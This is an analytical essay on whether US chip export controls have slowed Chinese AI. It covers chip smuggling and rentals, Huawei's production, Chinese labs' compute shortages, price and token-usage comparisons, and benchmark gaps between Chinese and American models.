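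CloudMatrix is impressive engineering but a doubtful example of self-reliance. Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million processor dies for its Ascend range, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Each 910C, the chip in CloudMatrix, contains two dies, so Huawei got enough dies for up to a million 910Cs. TrendForce also cites a report that casts doubt on Huawei's ability to build CloudMatrix machines in meaningful numbers.

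### Smuggled and rented chips

Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek's success was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, and companies could keep using the chips they already had. That was a fair reply in January 2025, but it is weaker now that the stricter rules are three years old and Chinese labs are still releasing strong models. A better explanation today for the labs' success is that they never stopped getting Nvidia chips.

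Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The Justice Department is investigating, and Nvidia's chief executive has told Congress that his company broke no trade laws. China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

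Renting is easier than smuggling and was generally legal until November. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that renting supplies a quarter of China's AI computing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing lab Moonshot of both smuggling and renting. He said Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 and used more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

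Huawei's own output is small by comparison. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the performance of an H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. The table converts all figures into H100 equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
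|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Bought legally or made in China by the end of 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia chips approved for Chinese buyers, if all are H200s | nearly 900,000 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | about 20 million |

The chips that the United States has approved for sale to China would add more computing power than Huawei's factories will this year. China's computing power still depends heavily on which chips the United States permits and how well it enforces its restrictions on the rest.

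### "Not been impeded in any apparent way"

That was Luk's verdict on Chinese AI in August 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the opposite. He told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also thought that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. But half of that gap came from how well the labs used their data, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the controls.

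DeepSeek had long outages and stopped accepting new users after R1 made it famous. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it had run out of computing capacity. DeepSeek rationed its best model again in 2026 while it waited for Huawei's chips. Heim and Huang expected this kind of harm. AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 per cent of their computing on serving users, so a lab short of chips can still train one excellent model but struggle to offer it widely. People abroad mostly judge a lab by its latest model, which makes such a shortage hard for them to see.

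The clearest evidence came in November 2026. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had planned to release its next flagship model that month but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on American labs getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay Z.AI's model further, into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the lag behind competitors could reach nine months.

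Luk's statement was therefore wrong about Chinese labs, whose best-known founder was complaining publicly, though it reasonably described what outsiders could see. Moonshot's forecast also weakens the inference Luk draws from his statement. If losing Nvidia chips would double the time between releases, Chinese labs did well partly because the controls leaked, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do under controls that worked.

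Allen goes further and says China might already lead in AI if the controls had never existed. Nobody can test this, but the right comparison is with how China would have done without the controls. Good Chinese models show only that the controls did not stop progress, which could still have been faster otherwise.

### Huawei's customers and Huawei's factories

Luk's case is stronger on the chip industry. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year before, and Huawei shipped 572,000, 86 per cent more, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These figures count chips, and an Nvidia chip usually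 does more computation than a Huawei one. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have most of the sales, but Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models.

Some of this was Beijing's choice, because it restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed it again. China was also pursuing its own chips before the 2022 controls. A state fund had been investing in chipmakers since 2014, and Washington cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. The controls added customers by giving Chinese internet companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to help a local supplier improve.

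There is some evidence of the coordination Luk describes. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. But the sector is still divided. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon sell competing AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented.

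Allen argues that export controls have not cost Nvidia much revenue, because since 2022 it has been able to sell every chip TSMC could make for it. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, has described begging Nvidia's chief executive over dinner to take more of his money. Chips that did not go to China went mostly to American companies, which benefited. Allen's argument addresses lost sales, but Luk is talking about the long term. Chinese engineers who learn to program Huawei's chips are less tied to CUDA, and Nvidia may not win them back when supplies are plentiful. The CSIS authors who call export controls a "short-term palliative" share this worry, and add that lost sales leave less money for research.

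Whether Huawei can use its opportunity depends on separate controls on chipmaking tools and memory. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. Huawei plans to work around this limit by stacking processor layers, but its AI chips won't use the method until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay about four years behind. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a more pessimistic forecast for Huawei, in which the best American chips go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027.

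Such forecasts have been too low before. The same CFR analysis put Huawei's output of high-end AI chips at 200,000 to 300,000 for all of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can’t match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. IDC's growth figure implies that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half alone, although the two counts may cover different chips. SMIC also has enough production lines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI considers this the tightest limit on Huawei's output in the near term. The United States restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

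Luk's argument therefore works better against the ban on selling chips, which gave Huawei customers, than against the ban on selling chipmaking tools, which limits what Huawei can make for them. The controls have not yet helped create a serious competitor to Nvidia, but they will have if China learns to make the memory and the lithography machines sooner than Epoch AI expects.

### Would a lead in AGI last?

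The controls make most sense to people who expect AI to become far more powerful soon. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their real purpose is to limit advanced AI, and that analysts who study only the chip market overlook this. If so, a few lost sales for Nvidia would matter little by comparison.

Amodei set out the theory in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. That AI could then help build its successors, so a temporary lead might become durable. But he said it was unclear whether the lead would last, so his version is more cautious than the one Luk dismisses.

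AI has since begun to speed up AI development, but the leader does not get all the benefits. AI coding tools, for example, are making it easier for DeepSeek to move away from Nvidia. Distillation also helps labs that are behind. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, an American model reduced the work a Chinese lab had to do.

Z.AI's delay suggests that American labs can partly close that route. They can also keep their best models to themselves. Heim and Huang noted in 2025 that the labs already held back significant capabilities, and outsiders can't distill a model that a lab uses only for its own research. The lab would still need chips to test the ideas the model produces, and American companies have far more of them.

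If AI doubled the pace of research at the leading labs, a Chinese lab nine months behind would be missing what used to be eighteen months of progress, even if the delay itself never grew. Each step in this theory is plausible, and some are already under way. Luk has a stronger case if he means that nobody has shown the lead would last. Chinese labs can use many of the same tools, and a nine-month lead would have to produce something decisive before they caught up.

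## Do Western observers underrate Chinese AI, as Luk says?

Because Luk doubts that the first country to build AGI would win for good, he treats the contest as commercial. He expects Chinese and American technology to diverge into two systems, each fairly secure in its home market, that compete for customers in neutral countries. He gives a lot of weight to price and everyday use.

Luk uses the AI Diffusion Framework as a rough map of the two sides. The Biden administration published this rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. It let eighteen close allies buy American AI chips almost freely, shut out China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, and capped sales to everyone else. The capped group is a poor guide to neutrality because it included Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO, as well as India and Brazil, which buy technology from both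 sides.

Open-weight models also make the systems harder to separate. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Willison found seven companies already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. An American company can run K3 on Nvidia chips, so its customers depend on China only for the model. Moonshot's licence requires larger firms that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3, presumably so that Moonshot gets paid.

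Chinese and American AI companies both face some competition at home from foreign models. Fortune (2026) describes Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models as a compelling option for start-ups that don't want to pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Willison describes a grey market, mostly in China, in which resellers pool accounts and sell cheap access to AI models. Some buyers use it to get around regional restrictions, which suggests that Chinese models don't meet all of their needs.

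### The 5G precedent

Luk's precedent is an argument over how 5G phones should correct errors. Radio noise corrupts some bits in a message, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver correct them. In a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, the bits belong to many small overlapping groups, and each group must add up to an even number. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of the bits until every group has an even sum. A polar code combines the bits so that some positions become almost immune to noise and others almost useless. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the rest with preset values that the receiver also has.

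In November 2016 the companies writing the standard were deadlocked. Most Western suppliers wanted LDPC, while all the Chinese companies backed polar codes, in which Huawei had invested heavily. As Luk himself noted, the standard adopted both. It uses LDPC for the data and polar codes for the short control messages that manage the connection. ABI Research later found that Huawei held about 23 per cent of the granted patents on polar codes, but no company dominated LDPC.

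This is a good example of a Chinese company winning a place in a world standard, but a weak example of technology splitting in two. Phones and base stations from different makers have to use the same code, so the two camps had to compromise. AI models don't have to work together in that way, and the chips they run on can diverge. But Moonshot uses OpenAI's request format, so a developer can switch to Kimi by changing little more than a web address. Moonshot can therefore win customers easily with a low price, but it can also lose them just as easily.

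### Are Chinese models ten times cheaper?

In August 2025 Luk claimed that Chinese AI prices were an order of magnitude lower than American ones. The best broad comparison comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported its findings in *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). On a standardised measure, CAICT put the average price of Chinese models in 2026 at 13.46 yuan, against about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models released this year, which therefore cost almost nine times as much.

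Chinese models averaged only 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025. For Luk to have been right at the time, foreign models had to average about 68 yuan, well below their current price. Foreign prices have also risen since then, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but his claim was probably about right.

However, an average can mislead because it compares models of different quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 and $0.27. Willison reproduced a chart from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which V4 Flash cost about three cents a task and several other Chinese models that scored no better cost ten times as much. The tenfold price gap holds for DeepSeek's small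 model but has largely disappeared among the most capable models.

Chinese services are also slower. CAICT measured an average of 78 tokens a second for Chinese models in August, compared with 113 for typical foreign ones, although the Chinese figure had doubled since 2025.

### Who uses more tokens?

Luk also suggested in August 2025 that Chinese token use might exceed America's. The head of China's National Data Administration had just said the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June, according to TechNode (2025). But Google (2025) had announced in July that it was processing over 980 trillion a month, or about 32 trillion a day, so one American company was handling roughly as many tokens as all of China.

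That does not quite refute Luk, because Google counts users worldwide and the Chinese figure is for use in China. But OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and others also had American customers, so his suggestion looks doubtful for the time when he made it.

China's token use has grown faster since then. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, gives the official count as 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and 175 trillion in June. It also gives a wider estimate of 500 trillion a day for June, which CAICT uses and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) also reported. Google reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, according to its *I/O 2026* (2026).

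| Date | What the figure covers | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | China, official count | over 30 trillion |
| July 2025 | Google, worldwide | about 32 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google, worldwide | about 105 trillion |
| June 2026 | China, official count | 175 trillion |
| June 2026 | China, wider estimate | about 500 trillion |

On the official count, China went from processing about as many tokens as Google to about 1.7 times as many in a year. Google has kept growing too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that outside developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models by October, or 46 trillion a day. In May, this traffic made up about a quarter of Google's total. If that share has held, Google now processes around 175 trillion tokens a day. None of these figures covers the United States as a whole, but Luk's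 suggestion is much more plausible now than when he made it.

Tokens are a crude measure of usefulness, though. By the Shanghai site's figures, a simple question uses about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent running all day uses 7 million, and a 90-second episode of AI-generated drama uses 5 to 10 million. Ten trillion tokens could be ten billion questions or one to two million episodes. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a Shanghai university's newsletter, also questions whether AI video is a new industry or just repetitive content. It points out that public rankings miss usage by the many Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government offices that run models on their own machines.

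### The OpenRouter figures

The most striking claims about Chinese models abroad come from OpenRouter, where their share of tokens rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 61.5 per cent by July 2026, according to 观察者网. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives a far wider gap for the last week of November, with 166 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14 trillion for American ones. It was China's 31st consecutive weekly lead.

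The figures in that headline almost certainly come from OpenRouter alone, though the headline makes them sound like a count of the whole world's AI use. 宋 (2026), in *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*, used OpenRouter data to report China's tenth weekly lead in the week ending 5 July, 21 weeks before the last week of November.

The comparison also leaves out models with too little traffic to make OpenRouter's leaderboard. By 宋's figures, OpenRouter handled 46.7 trillion tokens in that July week. Chinese models on the leaderboard had 23.45 trillion and American ones had 4.28 trillion, so the unlisted models had about 19 trillion. If all of those were American, the two countries would have been almost level. Chinese models therefore had at least half of OpenRouter's traffic, which is impressive, but their lead was probably much smaller than five to one.

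OpenRouter is also small. It processed 6.7 trillion tokens a day that week, about a sixteenth of what Google was processing in May. Its users are mostly independent developers, who can change models easily and care about price. Tencent was also offering its new Hy3 model there free until 21 July. Chinese models are winning these customers, but Google's Gemini app alone has more than a billion monthly users.

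The leaderboard does show how far Chinese AI has spread beyond DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Flash came first, followed by models from the phone maker Xiaomi, the start-up MiniMax, Tencent and Z.AI, whose models are called GLM. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. But Luk's argument is about neutral countries, and neither OpenRouter's totals nor Google's are broken down by developers' country.

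No post by Luk about Qwen, Kimi or GLM has come to light, and neither has a statement of his views on AI safety.

### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

On 23 October 2026 Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the best closed ones.

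American labs have released stronger models since then, so the gap is wider now. The index also leaves out models that the labs keep for their own use. Some of Kimi's progress may have come from the distillation that Kratsios alleged.

Still, the change in a year is large. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Understanding AI. Epoch AI, which uses different tests, ranked it fourteenth.

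Anthropic's security researchers found a similar pattern in a test of hacking ability that Willison quoted in September 2026. They gave models 100 tasks that required exploiting software flaws. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, never did. The exact gap is uncertain because the rates are so low, but a Chinese lab had gained a dangerous ability in about three months.

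Small models may matter more for Luk's argument, since he cares about everyday use. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August, can run on a good laptop. It scored 52 on the same index that month, one point behind a DeepSeek model about 60 times its size. Willison found that it tends to reason for far too long before answering. A company in a poor country could use a model like this without buying a cluster of chips from either side.

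### What did Western observers predict?

Luk mostly criticizes Western commentary by mocking it. He has made fun of *The Economist* for its headline "Is Xi an AI doomer?" and of a meme about "Chinese honeypot AI" (a honeypot is a trap with attractive bait). He also borrows a contrast that Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, draws between an America run by lawyers and a China run by engineers.

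The honeypot joke has some basis. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China, although it can't fully check what the model has learned. Wang's contrast may help explain why China builds railways faster, but it is less useful for AI, because American AI labs are also full of engineers and still have the best models.

None of this shows that Western observers underrated China. Showing that would require dated predictions that fell short of what China went on to achieve.

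The general public and most policymakers missed DeepSeek. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that six months earlier, few people in the West other than "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of it. The AI writer Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025) that November, guessed that most casual followers of AI could not have named a Chinese lab at the start of the year. Lambert added that many Chinese companies then took only six months to roughly catch up with the best open models.

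Specialists were better at judging Chinese AI. In May 2024, eight months before R1, Understanding AI named DeepSeek as one of three Chinese companies to watch. By the time Luk posted his thread in August 2025, people who followed the field closely already rated Chinese labs highly. On 30 July, Willison (2025) called it undeniable that the best open-weight models "now come from the Chinese AI labs". That summer, Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* compared 19 of them.

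The record on chips is mixed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (February 2025) described Huawei as uncompetitive and falling further behind, because its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. RAND was right that Huawei's chips would stay well behind Nvidia's, but Huawei has since come close to selling as many AI chips in China as Nvidia does.

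Western observers have also rated China very highly at times. Fortune (2018) reported that some experts thought China was winning the 5G race, so 5G, Luk's own precedent, is not a simple case of the West looking down on China. In January 2025 many people overrated DeepSeek's efficiency because they misread its $5.6 million training figure. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes US policy swinging from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" in the week between the diffusion rule and the release of R1. Such a fast change suggests that Washington had paid too little attention to Chinese AI to have a settled view of it.
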